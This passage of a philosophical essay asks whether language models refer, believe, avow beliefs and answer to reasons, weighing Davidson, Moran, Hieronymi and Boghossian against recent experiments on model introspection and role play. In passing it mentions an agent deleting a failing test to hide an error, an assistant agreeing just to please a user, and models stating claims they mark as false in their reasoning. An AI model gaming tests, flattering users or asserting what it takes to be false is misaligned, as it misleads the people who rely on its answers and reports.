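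With human raters, the side of Davidson's triangle that joins the two speakers runs both ways, because the raters respond to the model's answers and their preferences change what it writes. The exchange is slow, and a reward model often takes the rater's place. A rater can also respond to the world, for instance by looking up Australia's capital. But the side joining the model to the world is still missing, because everything the model learns about Canberra from this process comes from the rater's preferences.

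This is a serious gap by Verheggen's standard, because neither speaker should be able to settle a disagreement by decree, and here the rater always can. If she prefers "Sydney", training makes "Sydney" more probable. A child whose father calls a horse a cow can look at the horse, but the model can't direct the rater's attention to anything that would show she is wrong. Training therefore gives the model a distinction between answers that raters like and answers they don't, but no separate distinction between true answers and false ones.

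The gap is much smaller when the subject is the text itself. If a user asks for a reply in French or a poem of fourteen lines, the model and the rater both have access to the text. But most questions people ask an assistant are about something other than the text.

A coding agent can share more with its user. Suppose a program gives the wrong date, and they try to find out why. The agent runs a test, which fails, and both can read the result. The agent writes that the program ignores leap years, while the user suspects that the test is wrong. The agent changes how the program handles leap years and runs the test again. It still fails, so the agent withdraws its explanation and looks for another cause. The triangle is complete here, because the agent and the user each respond to the failing test and to what the other says about it. Neither can make the test pass by insisting that they are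 right. The agent's withdrawal also resembles the surprise of the man with the empty pocket, although whether it expresses a recognition of error is part of what is in dispute.

Ludwig's worry about common causes also applies here. The error message, the run of the program, the faulty line of code and the slip that produced it are all common causes of what the agent and the user say. But the user can narrow these down. If the agent deleted the test to get rid of the message, he would have grounds for thinking that it was responding only to the message. If it repairs the faulty line and leaves the test alone, he has grounds for thinking that it was responding to the fault. He can also ask the agent which cause it means. People find out what others are talking about in much the same way.

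The agent may lack the right history. Its weights stay fixed during the session, so the only history it gains there is the accumulated text. In training, it may have run many tests, but typically a program checked the results and no other speaker was involved. Raters corrected it at another stage, often about other things. It may therefore have had every side of the triangle at some time, but seldom all of them together. Davidson does not say whether that would be enough. He says it is unclear exactly what kind of history various kinds of thinking require, and he treats thoughtfulness as a matter of degree.

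Davidson also says that an artefact can think only if it physically resembles a person in important ways, and a coding agent has no body. But his reason is that the artefact must respond to things its interpreter can notice too, and the interpreter must be able to tell that it is doing so. The agent can meet this requirement for files and tests without a body, but responding to the failing test does not help it meet the requirement for its words for dogs and tables.

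### Inheriting a subject from other people

Wolfendale's point about black holes suggests a reply to Davidson. Perhaps a model's word "dog" is about dogs because the people who wrote its training text were writing about dogs. Denson relies on this kind of connection when he says a model's language is about the ordinary world.

*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* sets out and criticises the philosopher Steffen Koch's 2025 argument that language models can use names to refer. Koch starts from an idea of Saul Kripke's. Someone who has heard only that Einstein invented the atomic bomb is wrong about Einstein but is still talking about him, because the name reached them through a chain of speakers that leads back to Einstein. Speakers normally continue the chain by intending to use the name as the people they heard it from did. A language model may have no such intention, but Koch thinks its design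 can take the place of one, because developers build it to use words as the writers of its training text did.

The essay objects that training uses the text as data about which words follow which, not as sentences about anyone, much as a researcher might count how often "and" occurs in books of philosophy while ignoring what the books say. This comparison understates what training does, because counting "and" would not produce anything that could keep track of what Linda knows, and the essay itself says that a trained model has implicitly taken in a conception of the world. The essay also relies partly on ChatGPT's own account of how it works, which is weak evidence.

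The essay appeals to the designers' intentions instead of Koch's chain. A thermostat's display can be true because its makers designed it to show the temperature, and a language model's sentences can be true because its makers designed it to give true answers. But the essay still treats the human text as essential. It describes a swamp version of a language model, which came into existence by accident and without any training on what people wrote, and claims that its output would not state truths.

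Davidson could accept either explanation of how the sentences get their meaning. His interrogator was right to find meaning in the machine's answers even if the programmer had supplied it, and the writers of the training text could supply it in a similar way. "Canberra is the capital" would then be about Canberra, as it would be in an almanac, but it would not follow that the model meant or believed anything. The essay on names accepts this separation, saying that whether ChatGPT understands a question is irrelevant to whether its answer is true. *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* rejects even the inherited meaning, arguing that deference to other speakers cannot replace the intentions a model lacks.

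Whether a model could also inherit the ability to think about dogs depends on how indirect its history with dogs may be. Davidson says that a thought about stars or squid must somehow trace back to stars or squid. A base model's output about squid does trace back to them, through people who saw them. But the engineer's knowledge of dogs was also part of the history of the machine with the camera, and Davidson did not think that was enough. A later remark, which Verheggen quotes, suggests why. Davidson says there that a person's own causal history must lead back, directly or indirectly, to experiences of triangulation. A woman who has only read about squid learned many other words from people while both of them could see what the words were about, and she uses those words to understand what she reads. A base model has no words learned this way. It is almost the reverse of Swampman, who can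 respond to a squid in front of him but has no past with squid or with people.

A coding agent starts with a few words, such as "file", "test" and "fails". Verheggen allows that speakers can learn many words through explanations in other words, so the agent might use these few to learn more. It is hard to see how it could learn "squid" this way. "Capital" may be easier, because which city is a capital depends largely on laws and official decisions, and people publish these as text. If a user says "surely Sydney" and the agent opens an official document that lists Canberra as the capital, both of them can read it, and neither can change the text by insisting.

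## Whether a language model has a first-person standpoint

Davidson's interpreter works out what a woman believes from what she says and does. The woman rarely has to work out her own beliefs this way. If a friend asks whether she believes that the last train leaves at eleven, she thinks about the timetable rather than her own behaviour.

In *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), the British philosopher Gareth Evans observed that people who want to know whether they think there will be a third world war must attend to the same things, such as armies and alliances, as they would to find out whether there will be one. Philosophers describe this by saying that the question "Do I believe it?" is transparent to the question "Is it so?".

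### Avowing a belief and attributing one

Richard Moran, in *Authority and Estrangement* (2001), explains transparency by the agency a person has over her beliefs. When she considers whether the train leaves at eleven, she is making up her mind, and she comes to believe what she concludes. If she says "I believe it leaves at eleven" on this basis, she avows the belief.

Moran contrasts this with a patient in psychoanalysis. Suppose her analyst convinces her that she believes her brother cheated her, because this would explain why she never answers his calls. But when she thinks about her brother, she can't find anything he did wrong. She can attribute the belief to herself on good evidence, as she might attribute it to a stranger, but she can't avow it. In *Toward Criteria for Artificial Self-Consciousness*, Rousse (2026) adopts Moran's description of such a person as an expert witness to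 her own mind. The patient lacks the first-person standpoint on this belief, from which someone settles what she believes by considering what is true.

In *Self-Consciousness and Objectivity* (2018), Sebastian Rödl makes the stronger claim that judging that Canberra is the capital and knowing that one judges it are one act. Kant required only that a thinker be able to add "I think", whereas Rödl holds that the judgement already includes this self-knowledge. An obvious objection is that "Canberra is the capital" is about a city and mentions no thinker. Rödl replies that the objection depends on dividing a judgement into a content and an attitude towards it, which he rejects.

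If Rödl is right, a language model that judged would thereby know that it judged, and researchers could not test for that self-knowledge separately. But his claim does not help establish whether a model judges. It must also hold for small children, and a three-year-old seems to judge that her cup is in the kitchen before she can say anything about her beliefs. Rödl could answer that the self-knowledge in a judgement does not require the ability to talk about one's beliefs, but that would make it harder to say what a language model lacks.

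### Moore's paradox

In 1942 G. E. Moore pointed out that there is something absurd about saying "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is." Both halves could be true, since it often rains without the speaker knowing, but nobody can sincerely assert them together. Transparency may explain why. The speaker would decide whether she believes it is raining by considering the weather, and she has just said that it is raining.

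The patient is an exception. She can say, "My brother treated me fairly, but apparently I believe he cheated me", because she is reporting the belief as her analyst would. A speaker who could say such things about all her beliefs would be as estranged from each of them as the patient is from this one.

Suppose an assistant writes, "Canberra is the capital of Australia, but as an AI I have no beliefs." This implies "Canberra is the capital of Australia, but I don't believe that it is," which is an instance of Moore's paradox. One might conclude that the assistant has no first-person standpoint, since a speaker who had one would notice the clash.

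That conclusion is premature, because some people say similar things. The philosopher Paul Churchland argued that there are no beliefs, because the concept of belief belongs to a false theory of how the mind works. He could have said, "Canberra is the capital, but nobody believes anything", and meant it. His critics would have accused him of contradicting himself and of having a mistaken theory about himself, but they wouldn't have inferred that he had no view about Canberra. So a believer who holds such a theory can sincerely assert the assistant's sentence.

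The disclaimer is also weak evidence because developers can train a model to produce it whether or not the model has a standpoint. They could as easily train it to write "I firmly believe that Canberra is the capital." *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) reports that models describe themselves very consistently, but that their descriptions fit other models about as well. General statements such as "I have no beliefs" probably come from what a model has learned about AI systems. Asking the assistant whether it thinks the capital is Sydney is more informative. If it answers "No, it's Canberra", it is following Evans's pattern, whatever it writes about AI in general.

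Language models are sensitive to Moore's paradox. In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models whether it made sense for a speaker called Robin to say sentences such as "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that". Overall, the models accepted these sentences less often than coherent ones and more often than flat contradictions, as people do. In another version, a teacher had told Robin to read "The side gate is closed" from a worksheet and add a comment of her own. Acceptance then rose by an average of 53 percentage points when the models reasoned before answering, and by 40 when they did not. Most models could therefore distinguish asserting a sentence from reading it aloud.

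Zheng and colleagues also asked models what Robin would say in various situations and, separately, which situations could explain her words. In one situation, the evidence shows that a claim is true but Robin believes it is false. Most of the models predicted that she would deny the claim, and ruled out the Moorean sentence. But when given the Moorean sentence, the same models listed this situation as a possible explanation. Reasoning made such mismatches more frequent, and some models mentioned Moore in over 89 per cent of their reasoning. They seem to have applied a learned rule about the paradox without working out what Robin could say. In any case, the test concerns Robin's beliefs, and a system could answer questions about the paradox correctly without having any beliefs of its own to avow.

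### A speaker that can voice any view

The network that answers "Canberra" can also write a convincing post by someone who is certain that the capital is Sydney. This suggests an argument that it has no view of its own:

1. A thinker has a first-person standpoint only if it accepts some of the claims it can voice and merely voices others.
2. A language model can voice any claim, in the person of any character.
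3. It produces all these claims in the same way, by computing likely continuations of a text.
4. So nothing in the model distinguishes the claims it accepts from those it merely voices.
5. Therefore a language model has no first-person standpoint.

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, similarly concludes that a model has no unified perspective from which it endorses or disavows its outputs. He adds that picking tokens at random from a probability distribution is not choosing between them. That is true, but a program can always pick the most likely token instead, so the randomness doesn't settle whether a model has such a perspective.

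Murray Shanahan and two colleagues gave better support for premise 4 in 2023, when they proposed describing dialogue systems as playing roles. They considered a game of twenty questions in which the assistant says it has thought of an object, answers the user's questions, and names an object when the user gives up. If the user then regenerates that last reply, the assistant may name a different object that also fits all its earlier answers. Unlike a person playing honestly, the assistant had not settled on an object at the start. Shanahan and his colleagues suggested that such a system keeps open a range of characters that fit the conversation so far.

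A reasoning model can avoid this by writing "teapot" in its chain of thought before the first question. The game is also a special case, because nothing in the conversation or the training determines which object the assistant should have in mind. By contrast, if the user regenerates the answer about Australia's capital, a good model will write "Canberra" every time.

Experiments can also test Premise 4. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) trained simple classifiers, called probes, to tell true statements from false ones by a network's internal activity. They then had models play historical figures, such as Charles Darwin, and tested false statements that these figures would have accepted, such as that an ether carries light waves. On their scale, the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1.

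| Training given to Llama 3.3 70B | Shift of the false statements towards "true" | How often the model stood by them when challenged |
|---|---|---|
| 300 answers written in character | 0.05 | 14.2% |
| Fuller character training, including the character's descriptions of itself | 0.124 | 62.3% |
| Narrow training that made the model broadly malicious, tested on other falsehoods | 0.28 | 56% |

The challenge was "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." After the lightest training, the model identified itself as the character 98.4 per cent of the time, but it usually abandoned the character's false claims under this mild pressure. Its internal representation of what is true had hardly changed. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may instead measure something related to truth, such as how likely a statement is to appear in print. If the probes do measure truth, premise 4 is false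 for this kind of role play, because something in the network distinguishes what is true from what Darwin would say.

The fuller character training complicates the comparison with an actor, because it changed both the internal record and the model's willingness to defend the claims. *Simulacra as conscious exotica* (Shanahan 2024) discusses the idea that these systems "merely" role-play. An actor merely plays Hamlet because he has views of his own apart from the role. The assistant is also a character, and developers train the network in that character far more heavily than Sturgeon and colleagues trained theirs. The network may have no views apart from the character's, and if so, there is little to contrast the role play with. Even so, having an internal record of what is true, like Othello-GPT's record of the board, does not amount to having made up one's mind.

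### Who the believer would be

The philosopher John Perry once followed a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn bag, until he realised that the bag was his own. He had believed that somebody was making a mess, but he stopped to deal with it only when he thought "I am making a mess". *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) draws on Perry to propose that a model's self-report is about the system that produces it only if "I" refers to that system. Base models can be expected to fail this condition, because when a base model continues a forum post, "I" refers to the imaginary poster. With an assistant, it is unclear which of several things "I" could refer to.

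David Chalmers compares the candidates in his 2025 paper *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*. He introduces the term quasi-belief so that he doesn't first have to decide whether any of them has beliefs. A system quasi-believes something if its behaviour can be appropriately interpreted as that of a system that believes it. Interpretationists define belief itself this way, whereas Chalmers only stipulates what "quasi-belief" means. In a passage quoted in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025), he says that quasi-beliefs are easy to have, since a robot vacuum cleaner with a map has them about the shape of a flat. The vacuum cleaner avows nothing, so having quasi-beliefs doesn't require a first-person standpoint.

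*Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) sets out Chalmers's reasons for rejecting most of the candidates. He rejects the network because it is an abstract mathematical function, doesn't change during a conversation, and behaves too differently across conversations to fit any one set of quasi-beliefs. He rejects a particular computer because a provider may process one message in New York and the next in Texas, and a single chip can serve many users at once. A more promising candidate is the virtual instance, which is the network as it runs in one conversation, wherever the hardware is. But some services switch from one network to another during a conversation, and Chalmers thinks the user is still talking to the same thing. He therefore prefers the thread, a series of instances in which each takes over the conversation from the last.

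Jonathan Birch objects that little besides the transcript connects one step of a conversation to the next, so the lasting speaker is an illusion. Beckmann and Butlin answer that the network also stores internal results for every token and reuses them later. In Llama 3 70B, these results provide 64,000 links between the computation at the 101st token and earlier tokens. They take this as a reason to prefer the virtual instance to the thread, even when a service changes networks. However, the number is less impressive than it sounds, because the same network could recompute all the stored results from the transcript.

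The believer might also be the persona the model adopts. Beckmann and Butlin propose two views that make the persona part of what identifies the believer, either within one conversation or across all of a model's conversations. *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* gives a reason to take personas into account. When a user tells the assistant to play a villain, its quasi-beliefs seem to reverse at once. If the believer is the thread, it has suddenly changed its mind about almost everything, whereas on a persona view the villain is a different believer.

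Moran's account favours some of these candidates over others. Whoever avows that Canberra is the capital must be able to keep or withdraw the claim when the user says "surely Sydney". The network can't do this during the conversation, because its weights stay the same. The virtual instance and the thread can, since what they produce depends on what came before. David, in the story about the job reference, can't change his mind unless the author makes him. The assistant's character seems better placed than David, because no author outside the conversation decides what it will say, though someone who regards the network as the author will disagree.

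### Can models report their own states?

Several research groups have tried to find out whether models know anything about themselves that an outsider couldn't learn equally well. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models to predict features of their own answers, such as whether a number they would give was even, without first writing the answer out. Training on 30,000 examples raised GPT-4o's average accuracy from 32.6 to 49.4 per cent. They then trained GPT-4o on examples of how another model, Llama 70B, behaved. Llama predicted its own behaviour better than GPT-4o predicted Llama's, by 17 percentage points, even though GPT-4o was the more capable model. When further training changed how a model behaved, its predictions about itself changed to match. But the models failed on harder questions, such as those about a story they would write.

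A later test, on grammar, had the opposite result. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) compared models' stated judgements about sentences with the probabilities they assign to those sentences. A model's judgements matched its own probabilities no better than they matched a similar model's.

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) recorded the activity that a word such as "dust" produces in a model, added it to the model's activity during a conversation, and asked whether the model noticed an injected thought. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed the injection and named the concept about 20 per cent of the time. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the word. In 100 trials without an injection, the model never claimed to detect one.

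In another experiment, Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into the model's reply where it made no sense. The model later called the word an accident. But if he had also injected the concept of bread into the model's activity before that point, the model accepted the word as intentional.

Later work makes the successes look narrower. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, added trials in which the prompt pushed a model towards a concept without any injection. The four models they tested often reported an injection anyway, so they may have been detecting that something was unusual, whatever its source. Training can greatly improve the scores. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Rivera and Africa trained models to detect up to 95.5 per cent of injections and name 71.2 per cent of the concepts, with no false alarms.

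In November 2026, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues examined how difficult one such task is in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*. They altered a model's activity while it read one of nine sentences, then asked it which sentence it was. Their base model, the 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3, was right 89.6 per cent of the time, but a simple classifier that read its internal activity was right 99.1 per cent of the time. Early in the model's training, the classifier already scored 98.3 per cent, while the model's answers were no better than chance. On a network with random weights, the classifier scored 37.2 per cent, still well above chance. The alteration evidently leaves a trace that is easy to find, so a model can report it without any general ability to inspect itself. The trained model's score also depended heavily on where the researchers made the change, and was only 37.7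 per cent at a slightly later layer.

*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) is more favourable. It describes a model that, before answering, processes information about its internal state and regulates how it expresses that information. This is some evidence of self-monitoring. Together, the experiments suggest that models have a few limited abilities of this kind, which training can strengthen.

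### Why detecting a state is not avowing it

If models improved until they detected and named every injected concept, they would, on Moran's account, be excellent observers of themselves. The patient could be one too if she had a perfect brain scanner. She might learn from it that she believes her brother cheated her, but she would still be unable to avow that belief.

One of Lindsey's requirements shows that his target differs from Moran's. He counts a report as introspective only if the model first represents the state as its own, rather than merely putting it into words. But a woman who looks out of the window and says "It's raining" expresses her belief directly, and she need not have represented it to herself. The experiment with "bread" comes closer to Moran's concern, because it tests whether the model treats a word as its own. Even there, the model seems to settle the question by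 consulting its earlier activity, much as a man might check his diary to see whether he had meant to invite someone.

For the same reason, failing these tests doesn't show that a model lacks a first-person standpoint. People can make up their minds without being able to report what their neurons are doing.

Defenders of language models point out that people are often bad at observing themselves too. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers tended to prefer the pair on the right, but said they chose it for its quality and denied that position had mattered. This is a good reply to anyone who says that a believer must accurately report her inner workings, but it doesn't affect Moran's requirement. A shopper who is wrong about why she prefers a pair can still give up her view that it is better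 made when she learns that all four are the same.

A 2005 experiment is harder for Moran to accommodate. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people which of two photographed faces they found more attractive, then secretly handed them the other photograph. Most didn't notice, and many gave reasons for choosing a face they had rejected. These people resemble the model that accepted "bread" as its own. Moran could say that they made up their minds afresh when they looked at the photograph in their hand, so they avowed a real preference and were wrong only about their earlier choice. He could then defend the model in the same way, provided that it can make up its mind at all.

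In a more relevant experiment, based on Evans's observation, researchers could ask a model whether Canberra is Australia's capital and whether it believes this, then change the evidence and see whether both answers change together. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) proposes a similar test inside the network, checking whether a model's decisions and its reports about them share the same computation. Binder and colleagues suggest that their models may have predicted their own answers by silently working them out. Singh and colleagues don't count this as introspection in their demanding sense, but it is close to what Evans described.

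Agreement between the two answers still wouldn't be enough for Moran. The philosopher Alex Byrne treats transparency as a procedure: people find out whether they believe something by considering whether it is true. A simple program could imitate that procedure by looking up Australia's capital in an almanac. It would print "Canberra" when asked for the capital and "I believe it is Canberra" when asked what it believes. Its two answers would always agree, but no reason a user gave could change either.

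## Whether a language model answers to reasons

If a user asks the almanac program why it believes that the capital is Canberra, the only true reply is that it prints what the almanac lists. That explains the output, but it isn't the program's reason for believing anything. People can argue with a language model, and it produces reasons when asked. Whether it holds its answer for those reasons depends on what it takes to hold an answer for a reason.

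### Settling a question

In *Responsibility for Believing* (2008), the philosopher Pamela Hieronymi describes a minimal kind of responsibility that she calls answerability. A person is answerable for a belief if others can rightly ask her for her reasons for it. If a detective says that the butler did it and a colleague asks why she believes this, he is asking for considerations that bear on whether the butler did it. "I grew up distrusting servants" might fully explain how she came to believe it, but it wouldn't answer his question.

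The detective can be answerable for her belief without having any reasons for it. Hieronymi takes this point from Elizabeth Anscombe, who compared asking for someone's reasons with asking "How much money do you have in your pocket?" The reply "None" answers that question, but "I have no pockets" rejects it, because the question assumed a pocket. Similarly, "No reason, it just seems that way" answers the colleague, though perhaps badly, because his question assumes only that the detective has settled whether the butler did it. To believe that he did it is to have settled that question for oneself, without a separate act of settling it beforehand.

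On this account, people are answerable for their beliefs because of what a belief is, not because others decide to hold them to account. So how people treat language models shows little about whether the models are answerable. An assistant might have settled that Canberra is the capital of Australia even if nobody ever asked for its reasons, and even if everybody asked, they might all be wrong to assume that it had settled the question. A critic who denies that a model is answerable therefore has to show that it has settled nothing.

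How hard it is for a language model to settle a question depends on how much settling involves. A man who says "I think the shop is still open, but I'll ring to check" seems to believe that the shop is open while treating the question as unsettled. Hieronymi could say that he has settled it for now. But then settling a question amounts to little more than having an answer to it, and it is harder to deny that a model has answers.

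In *Controlling Attitudes* (2004), Hieronymi says that belief makes "self-reflective, language-using creatures like us" answerable to requests for justification. This explains why a dog doesn't have to justify its belief about its dinner. An AI assistant uses language, so the same exemption doesn't obviously apply to it.

The same paper distinguishes two sorts of reasons for believing something. The butler's wish for revenge bears on whether he did it. Hieronymi calls this a constitutive reason, because finding it convincing already amounts to believing what it supports. Suppose, though, that a witness will die unless she testifies convincingly that the butler is innocent, and that she is a terrible liar. She has an excellent reason to want to believe he is innocent, but she can recognise that reason without believing he is. Hieronymi calls this kind of reason extrinsic.

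The same fact can be evidence for a belief and a reason why the belief would be good to have. If a student's exam isn't until Wednesday, she has time to study, which makes it likelier that she will do well. Believing that she will do well is also useful, because it lets her enjoy her weekend. Similarly, "Surely Sydney" is weak evidence about Australia's capital, since people who sound sure are often right, and it is also a sign that the user would like the assistant to agree. On Hieronymi's account, nobody can believe something simply because it would be good to believe it, so if the assistant switches to Sydney only because agreement pleases users, its new answer doesn't express a new belief.

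### Taking the premises to support the conclusion

In *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference* (2018), the philosopher Paul Boghossian contrasts two people. A woman believes that it rained last night and concludes that the streets are wet. A gloomy man, whenever he thinks that he is having fun, goes on to think how much suffering there is in the world. In both cases, the content of one thought leads to another, but Boghossian concludes that only the woman infers anything. She makes the rain her reason for believing that the streets are wet, and others can assess whether it is a good one, whereas the man does not treat his fun as evidence of suffering.

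In an earlier paper, Boghossian (2014) explained the difference by what he calls the taking condition. To infer, a thinker must take her premises to support her conclusion, and must draw the conclusion because she takes them to support it.

This can lead to a regress, which Lewis Carroll described in 1895. Suppose the woman takes the rain to show that the streets are wet. If she needs another inference to conclude that they are wet, she must also take the premises of that inference to support its conclusion, and so on, so she never concludes that the streets are wet. A second regress concerns how she came to take the rain as support. If she inferred that the rain supports her conclusion, she must already have taken something else to support that claim, and so on.

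Boghossian answers that in basic cases it strikes the thinker as obvious that her premises support her conclusion, so she doesn't infer it. He adds that a general attitude can guide someone without further inference. A tennis player who intends to use her backhand whenever the ball comes to her left doesn't have to reason about each ball. In quick everyday inferences, he thinks, the thinker tacitly takes her premises to support her conclusion, much as a practised user tacitly knows how to unlock a phone. His evidence is that she could always put "so" before her conclusion.

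Other philosophers require less for inference. *Inference Without the Taking Condition* rejects the condition that a thinker must represent her premises as supporting her conclusion. According to Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017), in *Inferential Transitions*, it is enough that rules built into the mind guide it from one structured representation to another. *Against Boghossian, Wright and Broome on inference* (2014) suggests testing theories of inference by whether they explain why it is absurd to say "It rained, so the streets are wet, but the rain is no reason to think so", a relative of Moore's paradox. The taking condition is only one possible explanation.

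Boghossian quickly excludes machines from the kind of inference that interests him, because we don't hold them responsible for their reasoning. At most, he says, we hold their designers, builders or users responsible. But he accepts that children infer, and points out that adults tell them not to jump to conclusions. Users now tell AI assistants the same thing. Boghossian therefore needs a reason why we *shouldn't* hold assistants responsible, although the parallel with children doesn't show that assistants infer. He says we don't hold animals responsible because they lack control over their thinking, in the sense that they couldn't have done otherwise. It isn't obvious that this applies to a model that writes out a step, writes that it doesn't follow, and tries another.

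### An argument from causes

Hieronymi and Boghossian both distinguish a thinker's reasons from whatever else brings about her belief. Critics of language models can use this distinction as follows:

1. To believe something is to answer to reasons for it.
2. A language model's output results from its weights, the tokens it receives and sometimes a random choice.
3. These are causes of the output, and not reasons to which the model answers.
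4. Therefore a language model doesn't believe what it outputs.

Premise 2 is true, but human beliefs also result from physical events in the brain. Davidson argued in 1963 that a person's reason for acting is a cause of the action. If he was right, something can be both a cause and a reason, so premise 3 doesn't follow from premise 2.

To defend premise 3, the critic must therefore identify a relevant difference between models and people, and what counts as relevant depends on what "answering to reasons" means. If it means being assessable, the critic must show that no standard of correctness applies to a model's states. If it means being responsive, the critic must show that reasons as such don't affect what the model concludes. If it means being accountable, the critic must show that the model can't owe anyone a justification, however well it reasons.

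### Whether a model can be incoherent

In *Are Language Models Rational?* (2024), Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues distinguish people who violate the norms of rationality from things like toasters, to which those norms don't apply. They ask whether a language model that gives conflicting answers is violating the norms or, like a toaster, can't be assessed by them.

Hofweber and colleagues first consider what makes a state a belief. The standard of correctness for a belief is truth. A man who believes he is the head chef of a French restaurant is mistaken if he isn't, even if the belief makes him more confident in the kitchen, but he makes no mistake if he only imagines it. They argue that truth is not the standard for the internal states of a base model, even if those states represent the world. The standard is how well the states help to predict the training text, and a simple but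 false picture of the world might help more than a true one.

Post-training can change the standard a model should meet. If raters reward truthful answers, training selects internal states partly because they help the model answer truthfully. Hofweber and colleagues think that those states may then be beliefs, and that norms of coherence apply to them. The world contains no contradictions, so a system meant to represent the world goes wrong if it contradicts itself. A base model trained on inconsistent text, however, may contradict itself because it has learned that text well.

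They extend this to degrees of belief. To measure how strongly a model believes something, they ask it whether it is the case and compare the probability that it assents, *a*, with the probability that it dissents, *d*:

credence = *a* / (*a* + *d*)

Suppose a model's probability of saying that Canberra is the capital is 0.6, its probability of denying it is 0.2, and the remaining 0.2 goes to evasive replies. Its credence that Canberra is the capital is then 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2), or 0.75. Suppose also that its credence that Canberra is *not* the capital, measured the same way, is 0.45. The two credences add up to 1.2, but probability theory requires them to add up to 1.

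James Joyce proved in 1998 that for any incoherent set of credences there is a coherent set that is more accurate whatever the facts are, which is why incoherence is a fault in anything that aims at truth. One measure of inaccuracy, the Brier score, adds up the squared distances between the credences and the truth, which counts as 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one, so lower scores are better. Take credences of 0.75 that Canberra is the capital and 0.45 that it isn't. If Canberra is the capital, they score 0.25² + 0.45² = 0.265, while the coherent credences 0.65 and 0.35 score 0.245. If it isn't, the scores are 0.865 and 0.845, so the coherent pair is more accurate in both cases.

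Incoherence can also cost money. A bettor who is 75% confident that Canberra is the capital and 45% confident that it isn't would pay 75p for a ticket worth £1 if it is and 45p for a ticket worth £1 if it isn't, spending £1.20 to get £1 back. In *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, Goldstein argues that any system that predicts the next word is certain to make incoherent probability judgements of this kind. If so, language models can't be perfectly rational, but that doesn't show that the norms of rationality don't apply to them, since those norms apply to people and hardly any people are perfectly rational.

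Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, objects to the measure of credence proposed by Hofweber and colleagues. If a model has goals other than reporting the truth, such as sparing someone's feelings, the probability that it says "yes" shows what it is likely to say, not what it believes. Hofweber and colleagues accept that their measure doesn't work for a model that can lie. This limitation is serious because, in tests such as MASK, models write things that they mark as false in their own reasoning.

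A state can have truth as its standard without being a belief. Engineers design a weather station to report the temperature correctly, and if its two displays disagree, at least one is wrong, but nobody concludes that the station has contradictory beliefs. Hofweber and colleagues make a good case that the states of a post-trained model can be assessed for truth, but the weather station's displays can be too.

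They also claim that norms for *changing* one's beliefs do not yet apply to language models, because it is unclear what counts as evidence for a model that doesn't perceive anything. This is hard to accept, because they say that people get evidence from others as well as from perception. An assistant that reads an official document about Australia's capital appears to have evidence from others. Whether it uses that evidence correctly is a question about responsiveness.

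### The argument from rationality

According to Stoljar and Zhang (2024), in *Why ChatGPT doesn’t think*, ChatGPT does not respond correctly to its evidence. Their argument is short:

1. If ChatGPT thinks, it is rational.
2. If ChatGPT thinks, it is not rational.
3. Therefore ChatGPT does not think.

"Rational" here means that most of the thinker's inferences are correct, meaning that the premises entail or support the conclusion. *How LLMs Might Think* (Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager 2026) quotes Stoljar and Zhang's defence of premise 1, which is that if an individual never once responded correctly to evidence, it would be better to conclude that it doesn't think than that it thinks so badly. For premise 2, Stoljar and Zhang argue that any premises ChatGPT had would be about patterns of words. How often "Canberra" follows "the capital of Australia" is a fact about English text, and it would be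 a mistake to infer directly from it where a country's capital is.

Gottlieb and colleagues reject premise 1 because bad inferences are still inferences, so anything that reasons, even badly, thinks. A teacher who finds a mistake in a pupil's proof, for example, doesn't conclude that the pupil inferred nothing.

Stoljar and Zhang can accept this and still deny that anything could reason badly *all the time*. The teacher can recognise one line of the proof as a bad inference because other lines are good ones. If every line were unrelated to the lines before it, she might reasonably doubt that the pupil was reasoning. Gottlieb and colleagues draw a better reply from Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's account. A mind could have a built-in bad rule, such as one that leads from "If it rained, the streets are wet" and "The streets are wet" to "It rained". A mind with only this rule would reason badly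 all the time.

Premise 2 seems weaker still. It assumes that a model has information only about words, but Othello-GPT's record of the board suggests that training on text alone can also give a model information about other things. An agent that looks up a capital and reports what it finds also relies on more than word frequencies.

Gottlieb and colleagues think that if language models think at all, they only associate. They offer a test for association that doesn't depend on how a network works inside. Someone who was sick after eating lutefisk, a Scandinavian fish dish, may feel ill whenever he smells it. Telling him that poison made him sick, not the fish, won't help. Extinction can weaken the association, as he repeatedly smells lutefisk without being sick. So can counterconditioning, in which he comes to connect the smell with something pleasant. Gottlieb and colleagues conclude that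 a step in someone's thinking is probably associative if only extinction and counterconditioning can directly change it.

They apply this test to four ways of changing what a language model does:

- Further pretraining, they say, is extinction. A model that has read only "colorless green ideas sleep furiously" will stop following "sleep" with "furiously" once it has read enough ordinary text.
- Training on human ratings is counterconditioning. Low ratings discourage a model from telling users that they have asked a stupid question.
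- Changing the randomness with which a program picks tokens doesn't act on any particular step in the model's thinking, so it shows nothing about what kind of step it is.
- Chatting with the model looks like giving it reasons, but they argue that it isn't.

They argue that a reason can move a thinker only if she believes it. A model's beliefs, if it has any, are in its weights, which don't change during a conversation. So a model can't come to believe what a user tells it, and the user's reasons can't be its reasons.

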